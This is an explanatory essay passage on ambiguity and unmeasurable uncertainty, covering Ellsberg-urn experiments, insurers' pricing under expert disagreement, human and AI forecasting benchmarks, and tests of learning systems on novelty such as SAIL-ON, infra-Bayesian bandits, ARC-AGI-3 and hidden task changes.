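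If the person knew that the urn held at least one black ball, the ticket would be worth at least $100,000 and they would take it under maxmin. The decision depends only on whether the set includes an urn with no black balls. The rules of Ellsberg's experiment fix the set, but in most other cases somebody has to decide which possibilities to include, and there is usually the least evidence about the extreme ones. Under maxmin, an insurer that puts the chance of a £50,000 loss at between 1% and 3% needs a premium of £1,500, and one that extends the range to 5% needs £2,500.

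Supporters of sets of distributions can reply that a limit is sometimes easier to justify than a best estimate. An engineer may have good reasons to believe that a dam's yearly chance of failure is below 3% without being able to defend any particular figure. This is an advantage over a single prior, but the limit still has to be right. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption without removing it, since its guarantees require at least one true hypothesis. Its distributions also all cover the same list of possible observations, so none of them includes an outcome missing from that list.

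## Experiments with bettors, underwriters and forecasters

Ellsberg described how people chose between his urns but did not run a controlled experiment. Later experimenters offered real prizes and found that many people avoid unknown odds, though the proportion depends heavily on the experiment's design.

### Who avoids the unknown urn

Most of these experiments use two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mix. The person picks an urn and a colour to bet on. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour is indifferent between the urns, because the probability of winning is 1/2 with either. Someone who always picks the known urn may therefore be breaking a tie, which violates none of Savage's axioms. Prices are more informative than choices, because a person who values the two bets equally should ask the same price for both.

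Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, collected such prices from 142 people, mostly students, at a Canadian university. Each participant bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, which held ten balls each, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer drew a random offer for the bet, and the participant sold at that offer if it was higher than the price they had named. Under this procedure, people who value bets in the standard way do best by naming their true price.

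| Urn | How the mix of colours was set |
|---|---|
| 1 | Five red and five black |
| 2 | Unknown |
| 3 | One of eleven tickets, numbered 0 to 10, gave the number of red balls |
| 4 | One of two tickets made all ten balls red or all ten black |

Only 28 of the 142 participants asked the same price for urns 1 and 2. The third and fourth urns are compound lotteries, in which one draw sets the odds for another. Multiplying out the two stages gives a bet on either urn a 1/2 probability of winning, the same as urn 1. Only 23 people priced urns 1, 3 and 4 equally, and 22 of them also asked the same price for urns 1 and 2. Of the 114 people who priced urn 2, the unknown urn, differently from urn 1, 113 also did not price urns 1, 3 and 4 equally.

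The first 104 people could win $2 on each urn, and the other 38 could win $20. Seven of the 142 did not fit the pattern, so at least 31 of the 38 playing for higher stakes did.

These results count against maxmin as a description of behaviour. Someone who follows maxmin applies ordinary expected utility to known odds, so they should value urn 2 less than the other three urns and value those three equally. The results also suggest that avoiding unknown odds may be a mistake in arithmetic, which would make Ellsberg's problem a weaker objection to Savage. But *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk* found a much weaker link between attitudes to ambiguity and errors about compound lotteries. Most people who were neutral about ambiguity still misjudged the lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who judged them correctly were not neutral. Everyone in that quarter was among the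 more quantitatively skilled participants, so poor arithmetic cannot explain their choices. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the participating students and policy makers handled compound lotteries correctly when the numbers were simple.

Another experiment tests whether people avoid the unknown urn because they fear a bad mix. Suppose a bet wins if two balls, drawn with replacement from the same urn, match in colour. If the urn is half red, the chance of winning is 50%. If it is 70% red, the chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and no mix brings it below 50%. In a representative sample of Americans offered ambiguous bets of this type, 55% preferred a bet whose known odds were lower than the ambiguous bet's worst possible odds. Maxmin cannot explain that preference, because it ranks bets by their worst case.

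Attitudes to ambiguity also change with the likelihood of winning. In a panel of American adults, 58% avoided the unknown urn when nine of its ten colours would win, but 60% chose it when only one colour would. One explanation is that people treat unknown chances as closer to even than they are, so 90% seems lower and 10% seems higher. For losses, experimenters tend to find the reverse, with people avoiding ambiguity when a loss is unlikely, as most insured losses are.

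Some experiments find little avoidance of unknown odds. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let people choose which event to bet on. A large majority were neutral towards unknown odds and only a few were averse to them. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested the full set of axioms behind Savage's theory. Their subjects' choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known, but individuals differed considerably. No single rule describes everybody, and a sample average can hide the fact that some people avoid unknown odds while others seek them.

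*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models the same kind of choice. Several models, including small open ones such as Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1, chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls in unstated proportions. Most picked the known urn almost every time across a range of prizes, far more often than people typically do. Altering two models' internal activity to induce "sadness" moved their choices towards neutrality. The test recorded which urn each model chose but not the price it put on each bet, so a model that was indifferent but always broke ties in favour of the known urn would get the same result as one with strong ambiguity aversion. The models' training text also probably contains many discussions of Ellsberg's urns, and their answers may repeat those discussions.

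### What underwriters charge when experts disagree

Underwriters set prices for a living and can pool similar risks, unlike a student betting on a draw from an urn. In the late 1980s, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther began asking actuaries and underwriters to price hypothetical risks. They kept the expected loss the same and varied how precisely the probability was known. Actuaries pricing a warranty set higher prices when the probability of a breakdown was known only vaguely, and also when all the machines would fail together.

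In a survey published in 1995, Kunreuther, Hogarth, Jacqueline Meszaros and Mark Spranca received answers from 171 underwriters at 43 American insurers. One scenario was earthquake damage to a factory, with a loss of $1 million or $10 million and a yearly probability of 0.5% or 1%. When experts disagreed widely about the probability, the average premium quoted was 19% to 38% higher than when they agreed. When the size of the loss was uncertain too, it was 43% to 77% higher. Some of these averages came from fewer than ten underwriters.

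Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, distinguished two ways a probability can be unclear. Experts may agree on a range, or they may each give a precise figure but disagree with one another. American insurers charged more in both cases than when experts agreed on a precise figure. They charged most for floods and hurricanes when the experts disagreed, but most for house fires when the experts agreed on a range. In an earlier study, 78 French actuaries also charged more when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range.

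An insurer with an exact prior would also charge more, so these higher quotes do not show that the underwriters had no probability in mind. In the earlier pool of 10,000 policies, with an agreed 1% chance of a £50,000 loss, the average loss per policy was £500, with a standard deviation of about £50. If half the experts instead say 0.5% and half say 1.5%, and the insurer gives each group equal weight, the mean is unchanged but the standard deviation rises to about £255, because the average loss will be near £250 or £750.

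If this insurer uses one standard deviation as its loading, its premium rises from £550 to £755. An insurer that follows maxmin over the same two figures needs £750 before any loading. The two insurers would give almost the same answers on the questionnaire, although only the first uses a single distribution.

The same arithmetic can explain why insurers charge more when experts conflict than when they agree on a range. If the insurer treats every rate between 0.5% and 1.5% as equally likely, uncertainty about the rate contributes a standard deviation of £144, compared with £250 when the experts split between the two ends. The arithmetic can explain the opposite result for fire only if insurers interpret the same disagreement differently for different hazards. Cabantous and colleagues did find that the source of the ambiguity affected what insurers inferred about its causes.

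The surveys show that underwriters respond to the quality of the evidence as well as to the expected loss. They do not show whether a probability exists, and, as Keynes argued about Lloyd's, a premium indicates only roughly what probability an underwriter would assign. The respondents also weren't selling actual policies. In a real market, they might have lost business to competitors with lower quotes, and some might have declined to quote at all.

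### Scoring forecasts of events that happen once

Forecasting tournaments test probabilities more directly, by comparing them with what happens. Most use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by June. If they sign, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if they don't, it is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

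Lower scores are better, and forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.30.

Researchers can learn a good deal about a forecaster's skill by averaging scores over hundreds of unrelated questions, but almost nothing from one score. Although the treaty has no countable group of similar cases, the forecaster's own judgements form a group. Knight made a similar point when he wrote that a competent judge's errors tend to cancel out.

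The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying such judgements in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple rules for extending past trends outperformed the experts. From 2011 to 2015 he and Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency funded. They called the most accurate 2% or so of their volunteers superforecasters, and this group largely kept its lead in later years.

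*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, discusses later findings that undercut two common generalisations: that specialists barely beat well-informed generalists, and that accuracy falls as forecasts extend further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The 169 participants had made those forecasts in 2022.

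The tournaments are good evidence that some people can assign useful probabilities to unprecedented events. Knight's definition of uncertainty seems to rule this out, although it fits his remarks about Lloyd's.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, so that no AI system can have seen the answers. On a sample of 200, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

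By July 2026, the top system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events.

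Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Superforecasters usually discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute had itself warned that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also asked whether the systems were forecasting or just copying the market prices they were given, since GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

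*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would earn by copying the market price. The benchmark's index gives 50 to someone who always answers 50%, and 100 to perfect forecasts. Submitting the market price unchanged would earn about 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both below the score for copying. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system scored about 5.7 points above the copying score, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored about 4.7 points above it. The comparison doesn't refute the claim of parity, but it shows how much of a good score can come from a market that other people created.

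The forecasting website Metaculus runs a newer comparison between professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots. It has recruited a team of professionals for each tournament and hides their answers from the bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions in common. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the next round and the scores since 2024. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well.

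| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer round. The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to humans and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten positions. So the best AI systems and the best people are about equally good at forecasting ordinary questions that resolve within months.

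AI systems may still trail the best human forecasters on harder types of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes tests from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. A system choosing between actions needs answers to conditional questions so that it can compare what would happen under each action.

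### The same mistake many times

Good forecasters have found AI progress hard to predict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies were already at $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a famous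 list in mathematics, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

A 7% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens, and some AI forecasts were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Todd's examples are more worrying because most of the errors are in the same direction. He attributes his own early errors largely to doubt about whether a recent acceleration would last, and the same doubt affected many of his predictions.

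Knight's argument that errors cancel assumes that the judgements are unrelated. An insurer that had priced cover against twenty different consequences of rapid AI progress from superforecasters' probabilities could have lost on most of them in the same year. Its long record of accurate forecasts about elections and treaties would not have helped. The forecasters had been asked about each of these outcomes, so they knew it might happen, but they gave it too low a probability.

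### What a good score leaves out

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and co-authors argued in 2022 that forecasting tournaments reveal little about the risks that matter most. A yes-or-no forecast gives the probability that a loss will exceed some level, but an insurer must also know by how much. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that Taleb's group had misrepresented their research, which never set out to measure the tails of distributions. They also rejected a sharp division between yes-or-no probabilities and full distributions, and maintained that yes-or-no probabilities can be informative about tail risk. Taleb's group answered that expert judgement fails to reflect such risk, and that the expected size of an extreme loss can behave very differently from its probability.

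Suppose two forecasters each give a 1% chance that floods will cost a town more than £1 million next year. One believes that losses above that level follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, and the other believes the index is 1.1. They will get the same Brier score whatever happens. But if the loss exceeds £1 million, its expected size is £2 million according to the first and £11 million according to the second. Losses above £1 million therefore add £20,000 to the first forecaster's estimate of the town's expected loss and £110,000 to the second's.

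Tetlock and colleagues have a good reply in principle, because more questions can separate the two forecasters. The first gives a 0.01% chance of a loss above £10 million and the second about 0.08%. Questions about enough different levels of loss would trace out the whole distribution. However, nobody could score the answers in time to use them. Organisers who asked the £10 million question every year would wait about 10,000 years on average for a "yes" if the first forecaster is right, and about 1,260 if the second is.

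The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true chance of a loss is 2%, a forecaster who says 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.0001. That is one two-hundredth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, but an insurer that made the same error would charge half the premium it needs. Taleb's side is therefore right that a good average score does not qualify anyone to price rare disasters. The objection is weaker where a contract caps the loss, because an insurer that pays at most £1 million needs only the probabilities of losses up to that level, and it can check more of those.

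Neither side's method covers an outcome that nobody has thought of, because somebody must write the question first. Organisers can partly get around this by asking about effects without naming their causes, for example whether deaths from all causes will rise by a tenth, but they still have to choose which effects to ask about. A surprise can also make a question impossible to settle as written, and Metaculus leaves annulled questions out of its comparison between people and bots. The scores may therefore omit some of the events that would test a forecaster's model most severely.

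## Tests of learning systems in conditions they were not trained for

Researchers who build learning systems can go further than the organisers of forecasting tournaments, because they can change a system's surroundings without warning after training. Lehman and colleagues expect most systems to perform badly after such a change. They argue that the mathematical frameworks of machine learning leave out unmeasurable uncertainty, so training does not reward the ability to handle it. They call a system robust to such uncertainty if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

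### What reinforcement learning assumes

The main target of the criticism is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward it can expect. Most versions of the theory assume that the agent will work in the environment where it trained and that this environment won't change. Designers often vary the training conditions, for example by changing the friction of a simulated floor. But they have to guess which features will vary in the real world, so preparing the agent for unforeseen changes depends on their imagination rather than on the theory.

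The usual objective also gives less weight to later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a loss of 10,000 units a thousand steps ahead matters less to the agent than losing half a unit now. Moving γ closer to 1 extends the horizon but can slow learning. Some methods maximise average reward instead, but their theory often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

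Training usually consists of separate episodes that each start afresh. A simulated robot that strains its motors to finish slightly faster benefits in every episode, because the next one begins with undamaged motors, while a real robot's motors would stay worn.

Developers also release many copies of one trained policy, and the copies may all fail together, just as the houses below a weak dam may all flood together. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 a whole region has weather that a driving system cannot handle. Tests of single cars on random days will find a failure rate of 0.1%, but a fleet of 1,000 cars in that region will have 1,000 failures on one day and none on the other 999. The standard training objective does not account for whether failures happen together.

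Lehman and colleagues do not expect neural networks to fill these gaps by generalising. In their mushroom example, a network separates edible species from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. A new species may fall well inside the range that the network classifies as edible and still be deadly, because those two features may not distinguish it from the edible species.

All this shows that the theory offers no guarantee in a changed world, but systems trained under it may still work there. Lehman and colleagues concede that large language models, which learn from an enormous range of text, handle many situations that their training objective does not cover. They still doubt that a driving system trained only in the United States would manage in Britain.

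Meta-learning trains a system on many different tasks so that it becomes quick at picking up new ones. Lehman and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem from a distribution over situations to a distribution over tasks, because the designers now have to foresee every kind of task. Suppose a robot trains on thousands of mazes of a few kinds. Its best policy is to take a few steps to find out which kind of maze it is in, then carry out the solution it has learned for that kind. If no training maze had a locked door, nothing in training rewarded the robot for working out what to do about one.

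Ordinary meta-training produces agents that treat unknown odds like known ones. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) partly addressed this by giving their agent several models, whose predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in new ones. The agent learned from experience how to act when the predictions differed, and it became sensitive to ambiguity in simple choice experiments. Such an agent can detect that it lacks knowledge without having a list of everything it might lack. But it still learns how to respond to differing predictions from tasks that its designers chose, and models with the same gaps may all make the same wrong prediction.

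### Games whose rules change

In a game, researchers can change one condition at a time and measure the effect. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) defines a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which the effects of moves, the rewards, and the available actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. For instance, a rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game.

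The proposed tests would move an agent from its training game to close variants and then to different games. An agent that has learned standard chess would first play variants with shuffled starting positions, unusual boards or new pieces, and later poker and backgammon. An agent that has learned Mario would play fan-made levels and then Pac-Man. Each agent would see five or ten demonstrations of a new game and would have no simulator for trying out moves.

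Games that fit the definition can still be handled with probability. If somebody draws each rule change at random from a list of 50, an agent that knows the list can treat the current rules as an unknown and update its beliefs about them by Bayes's rule. The uncertainty becomes unmeasurable only when the agent does not know which games are possible, a condition that Samothrakis and colleagues add in their discussion. This condition is hard to meet with a language model, which has probably read about chess, poker and backgammon.

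DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had already tried to meet it in a programme called SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams designed agents while six others evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. In earlier research the same people had often designed both the agent and its test. The evaluators used eight types of novelty. In chess, for example, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return to the board after a delay.

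*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the board game Monopoly. Each trial began with ordinary games. The evaluators then made a lasting change to the game, called a novelty, and the agent had to report it and keep playing well. They tested the agent on more than 60 novelties, sorted into nine categories by type and difficulty, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. In eight of the categories, the agent detected every novelty without raising a false alarm. Its win rate after the change was between about 74% and 99%, depending on the category, compared with 65% for the baseline agent.

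The agent predicts the result of each move and compares the prediction with what happens. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is usually $50, and ends up with $477. The agent's logic program tries every fine from $1 to $500 and finds that only $23 fits. The designers did not know that the fine would change, but they had written the program to allow for different fines, so the correct one was among the hypotheses the agent could test.

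The agent missed a fifth of the novelties in the ninth category because some changes become visible only after a particular action. If a new rule applies only to players who own every green property, an agent that never collects them all cannot discover it. An insurer has the same difficulty with a badly worded clause that no claim has yet tested.

Agents sometimes did well despite poor detection of what had changed. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports on an earlier Monopoly agent that won 76% of its games when nothing changed. On one set of hard novelties it scored only 32% for detection but won 82% of its games. On another it scored 48% for detection, and its win rate fell to 29%. Holder and colleagues conclude that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting it, partly because some agents never relied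 on what had changed. When Thai and colleagues switched off the part of their agent that handles novelty, it still won 68% to 76% of its games, compared with 82% to 90% with it on. An agent can evidently survive some surprises without assigning them a probability, just as a policy limit protects an insurer against losses it did not foresee.

SAIL-ON kept its novelties hidden better than most tests, but not completely. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the organisers of the Monopoly trials periodically released a few of the novelties they had used, so the teams could learn what kind to expect. Thai and colleagues' agent also met only one novelty per tournament, and such a trial cannot show whether an agent gets better at handling novelties as it meets more of them. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues expect this improvement of a fully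 developed system in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. According to Holder and colleagues, people remained better than the AI agents on *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics tests based on the game Angry Birds.

### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

A Monopoly player sees the consequences of each move, but an image classifier may receive no feedback on whether its labels are right. Open-set recognition is the task of detecting inputs that belong to none of the classes a system was trained on. Holder and colleagues give the example of a new disease in medical images. An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the diseases it was trained on, so it labels the new disease as one of them.

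A classifier often gives a high probability to one class when an input is unlike its training data, rather than spreading its probability evenly. A standard model with two classes turns a score s into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the score grows with distance from the boundary between the classes. Suppose a mushroom classifier's score for "edible" is the width of the cap in centimetres minus 5, and every cap in training was between 2 and 8 centimetres wide. The classifier gives a 7-centimetre cap an 88% probability of being edible. It gives a 15-centimetre cap, which is unlike anything in the training data, a probability of 99.995%.

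More elaborate methods reduce the problem without removing it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a network that was trained on pictures of handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing. The network repeats each prediction with randomly chosen parts switched off and averages the results, which usually gives a better estimate of its uncertainty. For some of the clothes, it still predicted a digit with near certainty, while its predictions for some real digits were very uncertain. The approach works in another example from the notes, where a model trained on part of a wave reports growing uncertainty as its inputs move beyond that part.

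The uncertainty levels of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so a system that refuses to answer above some level will reject some familiar inputs and answer some unfamiliar ones. False alarms are the bigger problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

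Unfamiliar inputs can also fall in a gap within the training data. Samothrakis and colleagues trained two standard methods on points from a regular pattern, with a wide gap in the middle. On new points outside the gap, both methods had an average squared error of about 0.01. Inside it, their errors were 0.29 and 0.42. Samothrakis and colleagues think a person would fill in the pattern easily. They say a program that searches for a formula would also succeed, but that such searches become impossibly slow as the number of input variables grows.

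Even a perfect detector would only identify something as new. Lehman and colleagues point out that the right response depends on the situation, and that open-set methods do not provide that response.

### Preparing for the worst case

An agent that cannot recognise every surprise could instead choose actions that give tolerable results under every distribution in a set. Infra-Bayesian agents work this way, and Aryal and colleagues published experiments testing them in May 2026.

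In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, like slot machine levers, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 each time. The probability of receiving 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. In each round, a possibly adversarial mechanism that the agent does not understand sets the exact probabilities.

The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, which are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, and always pulls arm 2. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the possible pairs of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors that put all the weight on one corner of the permitted range. An agent whose prior puts all the weight on 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1. It does worst when the true values are 0.3 and 0.8, where it falls short of the better arm by 0.5 a round. The infra-Bayesian agent falls short by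 at most 0.3 a round, when the true values are 0.7 and 0.4.

The comparison puts Bayesians at a disadvantage, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. A Bayesian who treats all permitted pairs as equally likely expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, and so also pulls arm 2. The experiment shows that a dogmatic prior is dangerous, but a sensible prior would have avoided that danger.

The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this experiment. Even if arm 1 paid more often for thousands of rounds, the agent would stay with arm 2, because its only hypothesis is the pair of ranges, and no past result rules out any combination of probabilities for the next round. A hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its probability of paying as soon as the agent switched. But if the probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gives up an average of 0.3 a round, while an ordinary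 learner would soon find the better arm. An insurer would behave similarly if it charged for the highest loss rate it could imagine and never cut its premium, however few claims it received.

Aryal and colleagues designed a second experiment in which the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the arm that gives rewards more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. Both types of agent have an ordinary prior over which arm is better. The Bayesian agent also starts with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and assumes the worse case.

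| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who starts at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who starts at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who starts at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives rewards more often and then avoids it, because a trap would be on that arm. This protects the agent in risky worlds, but in safe ones, where the largest possible regret was about 40, it forgoes almost everything it could have gained. If these medians are typical, it does better than a Bayesian agent with a 1% prior whenever more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer choosing between them therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how likely a world is to be risky, a probability that the infra-Bayesian agent itself does not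 use.

Both agents also knew what a trap was and which arm would have it. The experiment tests them under ambiguity, and neither agent encountered an outcome it had not already listed as possible.

### ARC-AGI-3

Large general models have produced the strongest evidence against the view of Lehman and colleagues. In 2025, Lehman and colleagues supported that view by citing an earlier version of the ARC reasoning puzzles, on which language models had long done badly. They reasoned that a new kind of task that the training data barely covers is in effect an unknown unknown for the model. By that standard, the latest version of ARC is a fair test of their argument.

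*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds, and plan. According to *Schema* (2026), each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and its later levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. The organisers published 25 games and kept 110 back for evaluations and competitions.

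The score compares an agent with people playing for the first time. If people need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. Later levels count for more, and an agent's total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed. An agent that finishes every level scores 79% if it uses about an eighth more actions than people, 25% if it uses twice as many, and 1% if it uses ten times as many. A very low score can therefore mean either that an agent failed to finish levels or that it used many more actions than people did.

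People could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The results changed quickly after that.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

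The standard score for September comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits OpenAI's harness for the 99.9%. That harness explains the gap between the two September scores, but the model reached 62.7% without it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs, a smaller developer, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline.

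Astra's notes suggest that it worked out the rules of each game. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that the model kept a compact symbolic description of each environment. In one game it recorded the lengths of the mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the system impressive but said nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

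The models did not know the rules or goals of the hidden games in advance, and the best of them now play about as efficiently as a person playing for the first time. This is strong evidence that systems trained in the usual way can pick up new skills after training. It also weakens the argument about meta-learning, because an agent that can work out unfamiliar rules does not need a stored solution for each kind of task.

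But the games have a lot in common. Each is turn-based, is played on the same grid, has a reachable goal, and requires only elementary ideas such as objects and space. Developers can study the 25 public games for as long as they like. A wasted move only lowers the score, so a player can experiment with little risk.

An insurer could probably sell cover against a model's failure on the next hidden game in ARC-AGI-3. The same organisation made the public and hidden games for the same purpose, so a model's record on dozens of them is a reasonable guide to how it will do on another. In Knight's terms, the model's failure rate is a statistical probability, and the uncertainty about the next game is risk. The insurer could not use that record to price cover for an agent that runs a warehouse, where a wrong move can injure someone and nobody guarantees that a solution exists. ARC-AGI-3 therefore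 measures how well a model handles unfamiliar games from a known family.

This objection could apply to any test, since somebody has to design it. Holder and colleagues accept that the true open-world tasks are those nobody has considered yet. But the objection weakens as a system succeeds on more families of tasks that different people designed independently. Such a record would make it more reasonable to trust the system with an unfamiliar job, though it would not give an insurer a failure rate for calculating a premium.

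### Changes that nobody announces

An ARC-AGI-3 player can see from the start that the game is unfamiliar, but agents at work more often face a setting that looks normal and has changed in one respect. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on such changes in September.

Singh and colleagues started with tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. They had GPT-5.5 solve each task, looked for an assumption behind the solution, and changed the task's environment so that the assumption no longer held. For instance, if the solution saved a file in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. The instructions and the marking stayed the same. They kept a change only if it made the original solution fail and GPT-5.5 could still find another.

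| Model | Success on original tasks | Success after a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Average of all seven models | 84.1% | 53.4% |

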